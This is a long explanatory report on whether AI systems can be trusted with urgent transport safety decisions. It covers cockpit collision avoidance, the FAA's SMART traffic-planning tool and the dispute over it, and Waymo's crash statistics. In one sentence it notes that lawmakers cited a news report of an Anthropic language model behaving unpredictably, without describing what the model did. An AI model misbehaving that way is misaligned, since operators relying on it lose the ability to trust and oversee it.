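# Are AI systems robust enough for urgent safety decisions in transport that a person must act on?

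## What the question asks: reliability, robustness, time and who acts

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the safety work in aircraft, control rooms and cars. It forecasts congestion, detects obstacles and recommends routes, and in some vehicles it steers and brakes. A person often still has to act on the output, and may have anywhere from a couple of hours to almost no time to do so.

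Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, described the slow end of that range when he spoke about a planning tool for air traffic control. The tool notifies a controller that a slight change to one aircraft's path would remove a conflict, and AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain* quotes him as saying that this happens "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens". That leaves the controller time to look at the weather, ask a colleague or wait for the next forecast. When MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tried out a forecasting tool with a similar two-hour view in 2022, several alerts led users to phone other traffic facilities and plan a response together. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, is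 extending a planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its en route centres.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots directly, without a phone call to another facility. When another aircraft comes too close, a voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, Climb" and a display marks the vertical speeds to fly and the ones to avoid. An instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed is called a resolution advisory. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), it comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

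In both cases a machine gives advice and a person remains responsible. It is much harder in the cockpit to judge whether the advice is good enough to act on. Part of the difficulty is that "good enough" covers several properties.

### Reliable systems that are not robust

Reliability is how often a system gives a correct output in the conditions its makers built it for. A car's pedestrian detector is reliable if it nearly always finds the people on a dry town street by day. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. The same detector is robust if it still works at dusk, in snow, or when someone is pushing a bicycle under an umbrella.

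A system can have the first property without the second, and average figures can hide the gap. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary weather and one in 20 in heavy snow, and that heavy snow accounts for one encounter in 1,000. The overall miss rate is then

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1.5 in 10,000. That looks only a little worse than the fair-weather figure. On a snowy evening, though, the detector misses people 500 times as often as on a clear one.

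Cockpit collision avoidance has a similar weakness, even without machine learning. Its output can be wrong even when its logic is flawless, because the input may fall outside what the designers expected. The system gets another aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, a radio unit that answers automatic queries. The FAA warns that if a transponder reports the wrong altitude, collision-avoidance systems on other aircraft may issue wrong advisories or fail to issue one when it is needed. An aircraft without a working transponder triggers no resolution advisory.

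The usual remedy is to limit the conditions in which a system may operate. Its operating domain, which the standards call the operational design domain, is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) in which it is approved to work. A car might be approved to drive itself only on motorways, by day, in dry weather and below 60 km/h. It then doesn't need to be able to drive in snow, provided that a person or a system detects when snow begins.

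Even inside its domain, a system that learned from data can face distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it encounters in use. For example, a model might learn to plan airspace from a year of ordinary traffic and then encounter a day when the military closes a large block of sky. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by researchers and by operators of railways, power grids and air traffic services, lists such closures among the events that upset air traffic plans, along with sudden staff illness and in-flight emergencies. It also describes a slower drift, as growing demand changes the networks themselves. Similarly, a self-driving car on a dry motorway at noon, well within its approved conditions, may encounter a vehicle shape that did not exist when its developers collected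 their data.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an automatic braking system, it might include track tests, road records, an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails, and the reasoning that connects these to a claim such as "this car brakes in time for pedestrians in towns at night". A system without assurance may still be safe, but nobody can know that it is.

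### How much time there is

The time budget is the time between a system's output and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. That last moment comes earlier than the harm itself, because actions take time to work. Mussi and colleagues call it the "Last Time To Decide" and compute it by subtracting an action's lead time from the deadline. Their example comes from the power grid: after an overload alarm, operators have to intervene before the line heats, expands and disconnects automatically. Put as a formula,

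time budget = (deadline − lead time) − time of output.

In the cockpit, the formula gives much shorter times than the published figures. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 25 feet a second. If it needs 300 feet more separation from an intruder that holds its height, the climb takes 12 seconds, ignoring the time to build up the climb rate. A 35-second warning therefore leaves the crew 23 seconds to begin the climb, and a 15-second warning leaves 3 seconds. The FAA lists the longest warnings for high altitude and the shortest for the band between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground.

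The table lists times from longest to shortest. Some rows give published figures, most of which measure the time until the event and so overstate the time budget. The other rows are worked examples with assumed speeds and distances, for situations where the time depends almost entirely on those two values.

| Situation | Time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-flow planning | 1 to 2 hours | Notice before the expected conflict or congestion | Mussi and colleagues; AVweb, quoting Duffy; MITRE |
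| Rescheduling trains | Minutes to a few hours; minutes in an emergency | Time in which staff must decide | Mussi and colleagues |
| Air traffic changes in response to live events | Minutes | Time in which staff must decide | Mussi and colleagues |
| Conflict alert to a controller | About 1 minute | Time budget | Worked example: aircraft 30 nautical miles apart, closing at 900 knots; 1 minute for the radio call, the pilot's response and the turn |
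| Cockpit traffic advisory ("Traffic, Traffic") | 20 to 48 seconds | Time to closest approach | FAA |
| Cockpit resolution advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | Time to closest approach | FAA |
| Driver takeover | About 5 seconds | Time budget | Worked example: 108 km/h, blocked lane 250 metres ahead, braking at 5 m/s² |
| Emergency braking | About 0.4 seconds | Time budget | Worked example: 54 km/h, pedestrian 20 metres ahead, braking at 8 m/s² |

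Takeover here means the moment a person resumes control from an automated system, on request or unprompted. In both road rows, the time available is the distance left after subtracting the braking distance, divided by the car's speed. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres a second and needs 90 of the 250 metres to stop, so the driver has a little over 5 seconds before they must be braking. At 54 km/h, it needs 14 of the 20 metres, which leaves 0.4 seconds. If the distances were halved, the first driver would have just over a second, and the second car could not stop in time even if it braked immediately.

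A person has to notice the output, understand it, check it against other evidence and choose what to do, all within the time budget. The budget starts at the output, so it doesn't include the system's computing time, but a system that takes four seconds to work out its advice still uses four seconds that the person might have had. Designers could give people more time by making the system warn earlier, but earlier warnings rely on longer forecasts, so more of them would be about conflicts that would have resolved themselves.

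### Who acts

The same prediction can reach the world through a person or without one, and there are four basic arrangements.

In the simplest case, the system only provides information. A traffic advisory in the cockpit shows that another aircraft is near and roughly where it is. This helps the crew search, but they still have to find the aircraft, judge whether it is a threat and decide what to do.

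When a system advises and a person acts, the system's output is called an advisory. It names an action, and the person must decide whether to follow it and then carry it out. Advisories are used in very different jobs. In the designs that Mussi and colleagues describe, a supervisor who receives a plan for dividing up airspace can ask for an explanation and adjust the plan. They also describe "management by consent", in which the system carries out the action itself, but only after a person approves it. A pilot who hears a resolution advisory cannot discuss it with the system. The FAA notes that, despite their name, these advisories generally require the pilot to comply immediately. It also holds that the system does not reduce the crew's responsibility or authority. The pilot still formally makes the decision, but in practice that largely means not refusing the advisory.

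Other systems act while a person supervises. Such a system makes delegated decisions, which it carries out without waiting for anybody. The supervisor has to watch, recognise when something is going wrong, and step in. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes roughly this distinction in its guidance on machine learning. Its Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities, while Level 2 extends to systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight.

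Supervising an automated system can mean stepping in before harm occurs or making changes afterwards, and the difference is large for urgent decisions. A driver who watches an automated car may be able to brake before a crash. In the highly automated train rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues outline, supervisors review how the system has performed and adjust its settings, such as which trains get priority. In the most automated version of their airspace example, people can only revise a plan after the system has put it into effect. That is workable when a poor plan only causes some delay, but revising a plan afterwards can't prevent harm that occurs within seconds. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

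In the last case, the system acts alone, as when a car brakes before its driver has reacted. The person has nothing to do in the moment. Engineers and regulators set limits beforehand on what the system may do, and afterwards investigators examine what it did.

A single journey can pass through several of these. A car may drive itself under supervision for an hour, signal the driver to take over, and then brake on its own a second later. Each change gives the person a different job, sometimes with little notice.

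### What counts as AI here

"AI" in transport covers at least three families of technology, and they fail in different ways.

The oldest kind of system consists of hand-written rules and optimisers. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have long carried, mainly estimates the time to closest approach and issues an advisory when it drops below a threshold. Its successor, ACAS Xa, weighs the probable positions and speeds of nearby aircraft and combines a table of penalties computed in advance with calculations on board. Although some people would not call either system AI, this report includes them because they are the working example of machines that give people urgent instructions, and because engineers can inspect the rules or the table directly.

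Learned perception and driving networks get their behaviour from examples rather than written rules. A network learns to recognise cyclists, for instance, by adjusting millions of internal numbers until it labels the cyclists in its training data correctly. Developers mostly have to test a network to find out how it behaves on unfamiliar input. Mussi and colleagues argue that such opaque models often fail to meet the requirements of safety-critical work, because operators have to understand a decision to trust it.

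Large language models learn from large amounts of text, and increasingly from images and sound. They can read an incident report, answer a controller's question or draft an instruction, even on subjects nobody specifically prepared them for. That breadth makes it hard to specify their operating domain.

Evidence about one family of systems does not carry over to another. A long record of safe flying with TCAS II is evidence about its rules, its sensors and the crews who trained with it. It would not show that a neural network giving the same spoken instructions in the same cockpit was safe. Similarly, a language model's mistake on a rail timetable is not evidence against a lookup table. Evidence needs careful handling even within a family, because TCAS II and ACAS Xa give pilots nearly identical instructions but arrive at them by different methods. Mixed designs, such as the research systems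 for collision avoidance that combine neural networks with symbolic rules, need evidence about the combination as well as the parts.

### Three views

One view is that AI advice is acceptable because a person decides. Duffy put this briefly in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*: "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans". A second view is that AI should not be used for urgent decisions until it is far better assured. A third is that a system good enough for urgent decisions should carry them out itself, within set limits.

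These positions are not very far apart when there are two hours to decide. They diverge as the time shrinks, mainly because their defenders disagree about what people can do in the time available. The first view depends on a person being able to recognise a wrong output and do something else before time runs out. If people mostly cannot, requiring their approval settles who is to blame without making the journey safer. Defenders of the second view conclude that the machine should be left out, while defenders of the third conclude that it should act without waiting for the person.

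Delegating a decision to an AI system makes sense only if the system is fast and accurate throughout its operating domain and something reliably detects when it has left that domain. Someone who expects performance to decline gradually in unusual conditions will allow delegation in a wider range of conditions than someone who expects sudden, confident errors.

The answer also depends on the standard used. A system could be required to fail less often than an unaided person, less often than the equipment already installed, or less often than a fixed rate that a regulator sets. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, particularly if it prevents many ordinary accidents but causes a few that no human would have caused. Even with an agreed rate, it is difficult to show that a system meets it when the failures are very rare. A demand that systems be "far better assured" therefore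 has no clear meaning until someone states what evidence would satisfy it.

Views also differ on what should happen in the meantime. If a system would have prevented collisions, keeping it out of use means that people are hurt in those collisions, and they are harder to identify than people hurt by a system introduced too early.

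## Advice with a person deciding: the case for and against

The FAA's air traffic planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is a prominent example of AI advice that people are free to refuse. It recommends changes to flights, FAA staff review every recommendation, and controllers still keep aircraft apart as they did before. Officials have defended it by pointing to these human roles since they launched it in September 2026. Members of Congress have asked the FAA to stop using it until they know more about how the agency tested it.

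### From 200 data streams to a changed flight

FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short public summary, describes the tool as a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems and updates its traffic forecasts through the day. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a block of airspace. It then recommends a remedy, such as a different departure time or route.

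According to Ryan, FAA specialists in Washington then analyse the output and send suggested schedule changes to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationally. The recommendations next go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

In a hypothetical case, thunderstorms are due to close part of the sky west of Washington at five o'clock. At three, the software predicts that 40 flights will enter a neighbouring sector that can take 30 in that hour. It recommends holding six of them on the ground and sending four others further south. A specialist who knows that the storms have slowed may drop half the proposal. The manager of a facility to the south may decline the rest because two controllers are off sick. If everyone agrees but the forecast turns out wrong, some flights leave late unnecessarily, and the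 controllers in the busy sector still keep aircraft apart, however many arrive.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. Belmore (2026), in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, reported that it started in a "limited mode". *Flying* magazine had earlier described a first deployment focused on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

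Air Space Intelligence, which already sells planning software to airlines, builds SMART. It won the contract in June, and the trade publication The Air Current named Palantir and Thales as its competitors. FedScoop, a government technology news site, put the contract at nearly $876 million over 12 years. That sum also pays for a central data platform for the command center, of which SMART is one part.

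According to early FAA results, SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the 50 days between its launch and the November announcement, or between three and four a day. The reroutes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total.

These figures measure efficiency, not safety. A safety measure would compare outcomes with and without SMART, for example how often aircraft came closer together than the rules allow or how often sectors were overloaded. The figures also leave out how many recommendations SMART made and how many people declined, so they don't show how often it was wrong.

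A planning tool can still affect safety indirectly. If it spreads traffic more evenly, fewer controllers will face an overloaded sector. But the FAA also lists "maximizing existing airspace capacity" among SMART's benefits. If the agency uses better forecasts to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, controllers will have less slack when a forecast is wrong.

### The case for advice

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave the short version to Reuters, in a remark that appears in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*: "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools." Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

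1. The tool takes in more than a person can.
2. A person can refuse a wrong suggestion.
3. There is time to refuse it.

If all three are true, good suggestions help and bad ones cost little more than the effort of rejecting them.

In support of the first premise, the FAA says that without SMART, airlines and the agency often plan from different data and on different timelines, so they may discover a conflict only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. With a shared forecast, they should discover it sooner. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, called the product "commercially proven technology" in the FAA's announcement of the contract.

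The evidence from commercial use comes from airlines. In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines said it took a while to persuade the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow its flights, that the company's earlier tool was "a decision-making aid" that would not "run rogue". The same story notes that sceptics doubt the technology can scale up from airline dispatch to the whole of US airspace. Their doubt is reasonable, because an airline's tool can treat most other traffic as given, while a national tool has to weigh every airline's flights against each other. A national tool's advice also changes the traffic it predicts.

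The second premise rests on the FAA's statements at the launch that its staff review all of SMART's recommendations, that local leadership can accept or decline them, and that the tool cannot take control of an aircraft. For the third premise, the FAA promises in its summary to find conflicts "while there is still time and room to address them", and Duffy's figure of an hour and a half to two hours suggests how much time that is.

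The first two premises are in tension. If SMART does take in more than a planner can, a suggestion the planner disagrees with may be wrong, or it may reflect something in the 200 data streams that the planner has not seen. The right to refuse a suggestion is useful only if the planner can tell which is the case.

With two hours to decide, the planner can find out what a suggestion is based on without having to predict traffic better than the software does. The third premise therefore supports the second, because without that time the veto is mostly a formality.

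Several layers of review help too, provided that each reviewer does some independent checking. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the specialist, the command center and the local manager each miss one bad recommendation in ten. If their misses are independent, the share of bad recommendations that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. If the command center and the local manager simply trust that the specialist has checked, the share is one in ten, a hundred times worse, although the procedure looks the same on paper. Even independent-minded reviewers can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same faulty weather feed.

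If a bad plan passes review, controllers can still hold or turn individual aircraft when too many arrive at once. This strong safeguard would exist even if nobody had reviewed the plan. Much of the safety in the SMART arrangement therefore comes from SMART not separating aircraft at all.

### The case against

On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers, including Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), wrote to Duffy and Bedford to ask for a pause. Their main complaint was that they had "not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports". They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk document before the launch, and whether it had waived or shortened any review steps to meet the date. They also asked how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

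The letter cites a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had applied that label to SMART. FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the department's launch announcement, presents SMART as an air traffic control management tool. That makes it harder for the department to argue that SMART is a planning layer and so doesn't control traffic.

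The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without publishing the results. But the human veto is a poor answer to the complaint, because the managers who hold the veto need those results more than anyone. If they know that the forecasts tend to go wrong when thunderstorms form quickly, they will check recommendations more carefully on a stormy afternoon. If they don't know the tool's weaknesses, they have to doubt every recommendation equally or, more likely on a busy day, trust them all.

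Some of the letter's other evidence is weaker. It mentions recent AI cybersecurity incidents and unpredictable behaviour, citing a news report about an Anthropic model as its example. Misbehaviour by a general-purpose language model is weak evidence about software that forecasts traffic, unless SMART contains such a model. The lawmakers didn't know whether it does, and asked. They also recalled the January 2025 collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near Reagan National, which killed 67 people. The collision explains why people in the region are worried, but controllers and pilots were responsible for keeping those two aircraft apart in the final minutes, and SMART doesn't change that responsibility.

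Controllers had their own grievance, which became public partly through Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National and who co-chairs Congress's bipartisan AI caucus. In his launch-day statement, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned that the FAA neither consulted controllers on the tool's design nor trained them before putting it into use. According to several sources cited in the October letter, frontline staff heard of the launch days in advance or not at all. The letter asks what consultation took place with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and whether the FAA had met its bargaining obligations.

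This is partly a labour dispute, but it also matters for safety. Controllers know from experience which plans fail, for instance because two sectors that look separate on a map share a radio frequency when staffing is short. Testing without them could miss such problems.

Airlines also seem to have been uneasy, although the chief executives of four of the largest praised SMART in the FAA's announcement. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (LampLighter, 2026), a forum post, relays a Politico report that the FAA's vague account of its plans confused the industry for weeks, until officials described a more modest rollout. The FAA narrowed the plan after hearing objections, which counts a little in its favour.

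Another worry is that staff will follow SMART's advice out of habit, even if nobody orders them to. If most recommendations turn out well, checking them starts to feel like wasted effort, and a manager who declines one that would have worked has to explain the resulting delays. The lawmakers cite research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, and note that overwork makes it worse.

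They also asked how much weight controllers should give SMART's recommendations, and whether controllers can override one after local leadership has accepted it. This matters because a local manager accepts or vetoes the plan, but a different person, the controller at the radar screen, works the traffic it produces. When officials say that a human decides, it matters which person they mean and what that person can see.

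The critics' remaining fear is that SMART, which starts with months or hours of notice, could gradually move to shorter horizons as its users come to trust it. There are some grounds for this. The Air Current reported that the software could fundamentally change how US airspace operates, and that Bedford was personally leading the programme. The FAA says in its summary that controllers remain responsible for separation and that SMART "helps them do that". The summary describes continuous updates through the day but gives no minimum notice below which the tool must stop making recommendations.

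So far, though, drift is a prediction. The FAA has announced no plan to use SMART for last-minute conflicts, and the reported reroutes are not a sign of drift, since the summary included routes as well as departure times from the start. The FAA could largely settle the matter by writing a minimum notice, say 45 minutes, into the tool's operating domain and requiring a new safety review before anyone shortens it.

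### What Beyer asked for, before and after

Beyer's position changed during these weeks. On 21 September he accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs". He wanted it to suspend SMART at least until controller feedback and independently verified stress testing had shown "beyond doubt" that the technology was safe.

Beyer then spoke to Bedford. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Beyer called it "a good conversation" and that it had relieved some of his worries. A week later, he still helped lead the letter (Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026).

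The letter still demanded a pause, but only until its signatories could better understand the FAA's decision-making, rollout and evaluation plan. A joint letter may not match Beyer's own view exactly, but this demand was easier to meet, because the FAA could publish documents, whereas no amount of testing can put a system's safety beyond doubt. Reassuring one congressman in a private conversation gives controllers and passengers nothing to check.

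The lawmakers set a deadline of 19 October and understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment. The 90 days would end on 20 December if counted from the launch. The FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The agency had said at the launch that it would expand SMART gradually over several months, so it may never have regarded the 90 days as a condition. But if the evaluation was meant to inform the decision to expand, the FAA decided too early.

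### The case for keeping AI out of urgent decisions for now

SMART's critics have mostly asked for better information about a slow tool. Some of their language, such as Ocasio-Cortez's remark that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error", reflects a more general argument that AI should stay out of urgent decisions until someone has shown that it is good enough. That argument applies much better to the cockpit, or to the last minute a controller has to act, than to SMART.

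One argument against using AI for these decisions is that when a wrong output can cause harm within seconds, there is no second reviewer or later forecast to correct it, and often no controller. Safety then depends heavily on how often the system is wrong, and only evidence from the conditions in which people will use it can establish that rate. Until such evidence exists, on this view, people should keep making these decisions with their existing equipment, whose failures they have had decades to study.

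In *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025), an aviation chief executive makes the related argument that we should "never really give the full reins to a computer". This is an objection to delegating decisions, and someone who holds it could still accept SMART. The article also claims that AI cannot react quickly enough for the complexity of air traffic control. That claim is over a year old and could be tested, for example by giving language models simulated traffic to control.

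The argument for waiting is strong, but it is easy to take too far. Airliners already carry machines that tell pilots to climb or descend within seconds, and few people want to remove them. So neither urgency alone nor the fact that the instruction comes from a computer is enough reason to object. The argument does support requiring stricter assurance when people have less time to act. Under that rule, a lookup table that engineers have examined entry by entry might qualify for a job that a new neural network does not.

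Waiting also has risks, because controllers would keep working without the tool, and the lawmakers themselves describe them as overworked and short of colleagues. The FAA answers that its towers have about 11,000 controllers, the most in a decade. If the lawmakers are right about the workload, unaided controllers are less safe than the argument for waiting assumes, and a tool that catches a tired person's mistakes could save lives even if it makes some of its own. Beyer would reply that the FAA should fix a shortage by adding controllers. He called it "unacceptable to use AI as a substitute" for rebuilding the workforce. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, similarly reported critics who think SMART leaves the bigger problems of air traffic control unsolved. But training controllers takes years, and the FAA can use AI while it trains them.

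Requiring operational evidence before a system enters service also risks deadlock, if that evidence can only be gathered in service. Developers can partly avoid this by running the system on live traffic with its advice hidden from controllers, then comparing that advice with what happened. Such a trial would show whether the advice was correct, but not how a controller with ten seconds left would respond to it.

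### How far the lesson of SMART extends

SMART is weak evidence about urgent advice, whether it succeeds or fails. Five years without contributing to an accident would be a good record for a system with hours of notice, three sets of reviewers and controllers who still separate every aircraft. But most of those reviewers could not check urgent advice, because nobody can forward a recommendation from Washington to Warrenton to a local manager in 20 seconds. A pilot who has 3 to 23 seconds to begin a climb would be relying on the advice itself, which SMART's safety record tests least.

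Failure would be just as hard to interpret. If SMART caused a week of gridlock on the East Coast, it would show that the forecasts were poor or that managers trusted them too much, but not that a different system, built to spot two aircraft on converging paths, gives bad warnings.

The FAA could make SMART more informative with little effort. The lawmakers asked whether it records which recommendations people accept and which they override. If it does, and if it also records how much notice each recommendation gave, analysts could calculate what share of the wrong recommendations people caught with two hours, one hour, and half an hour left. If that share fell steeply at half an hour, that would be a reason for caution about relying on a human veto when there is even less time.

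## Letting the system act alone within set limits: the case for and against

If a human veto is worth little when only seconds remain, one answer is to stop making the system wait for it. The argument goes like this:

1. When the time budget is very short, waiting for a person adds delay and another chance of error.
2. Developers can confine a system to an operating domain in which it is measurably safer than people.
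3. So in that domain, when there is that little time, the system should act and not advise.

Part of the first premise can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose the car in the earlier emergency-braking example only sounded an alarm, and the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond (an assumed figure). The car would cover 22.5 metres before the brakes came on. Because the pedestrian was 20 metres away, even a perfectly accurate alarm would not prevent the collision.

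The second premise needs data, and the premises alone don't support the conclusion. "Safer than people" is an imprecise comparison, because the alternative to a driverless car may be an alert driver whose car also has automatic braking. The system also needs a safe fallback for when it reaches the edge of its operating domain.

### A narrow task and a closed track

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is allowed to do one thing on its own, which is to pull a fighter aircraft away from the ground. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. A computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the two come too close, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked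 out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a conventional algorithm with an unusually well-defined task. The ground doesn't move, engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls, and the right response to approaching terrain is nearly always the same. The system acts only after a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with normal flying, and the pilot can override it.

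Automation that shares control continuously can be much worse. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, flew F-18s for three years. Computers move the control surfaces on these jets, and pilots could not always tell whether they or the computer was in control. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recalls that one person a month died on average in those years, and she attributes the deaths to problems between people and machines.

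Driverless metros rely on a controlled setting. Vancouver has run trains without drivers since the mid-1980s and Copenhagen since 2002. The signalling system sets how far each train may go. If a train loses contact with it, the train brakes, and stopping is nearly always safe. Fences, tunnels and, in many stations, platform doors keep people and road traffic off the track.

These systems show that people will accept machines acting alone when lives are at stake. They are weak evidence of how a learned driving system would perform on a city street, where other people do unexpected things and the right response varies.

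### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the best-documented record on open streets. The safety figures it announced in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo, 2026).

The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rows below the first three break down the injury crashes by type.

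| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
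| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90–99% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from the standard Poisson formula for rare events, applied to the counts with the human rate treated as exact. They allow for chance but not for mistakes in the benchmark.

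Rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Waymo's cars probably don't cause most of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a separate study in which driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. It seems that more often another driver hits the Waymo from behind. The counts can't show whether the Waymo had braked in a way that driver did not expect.

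Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo researchers, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that used the same approach over 56.7 million miles. In its summary of the paper, Waymo reports reductions of 92% for pedestrian injury crashes, 82% for cyclists and 96% for intersections. The current figures are about the same, although the mileage has grown almost fivefold. The newer total includes the older miles, so it is not a fully separate test, but most of the miles are new.

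### How fair is the human benchmark?

Waymo's researchers base their benchmark on police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

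The last step corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about any crash with an alleged injury. The researchers therefore divide the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks do not include this correction.

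Some differences between the Waymo and human data remain. The human mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cars are also sometimes empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are down by 95%.

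A more serious complaint is that the benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. A careful driver may reasonably want a machine that is safer than careful drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars. Property-damage claims were 88% and 86% lower. Because recent cars often have automatic braking and similar aids, the comparison with them is the closest to one between a machine acting alone and a person helped by a machine. It still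 includes drunk drivers, though presumably not all of them, since some drive older cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and discarded crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of raising the human figures. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The IIHS is not entirely independent, since Waymo lists its chief research officer among its "research partners", but the method is different and the injury result is nearly the same.

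The city figures agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries and covers an earlier period with far fewer miles. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but its sample was small. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there after 21 million miles. The evidence that the cars are safer is strong, but how much safer depends on which crashes one counts.

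### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a difference to be statistically significant. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would involve about three or four deaths, so there are few deaths to compare. This estimate is rough because the national average includes rural roads and freeways.

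The row for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes Waymo has classified were fatal. Waymo relies on police reports to classify crashes, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The row can't show whether the cars prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent serious injuries.

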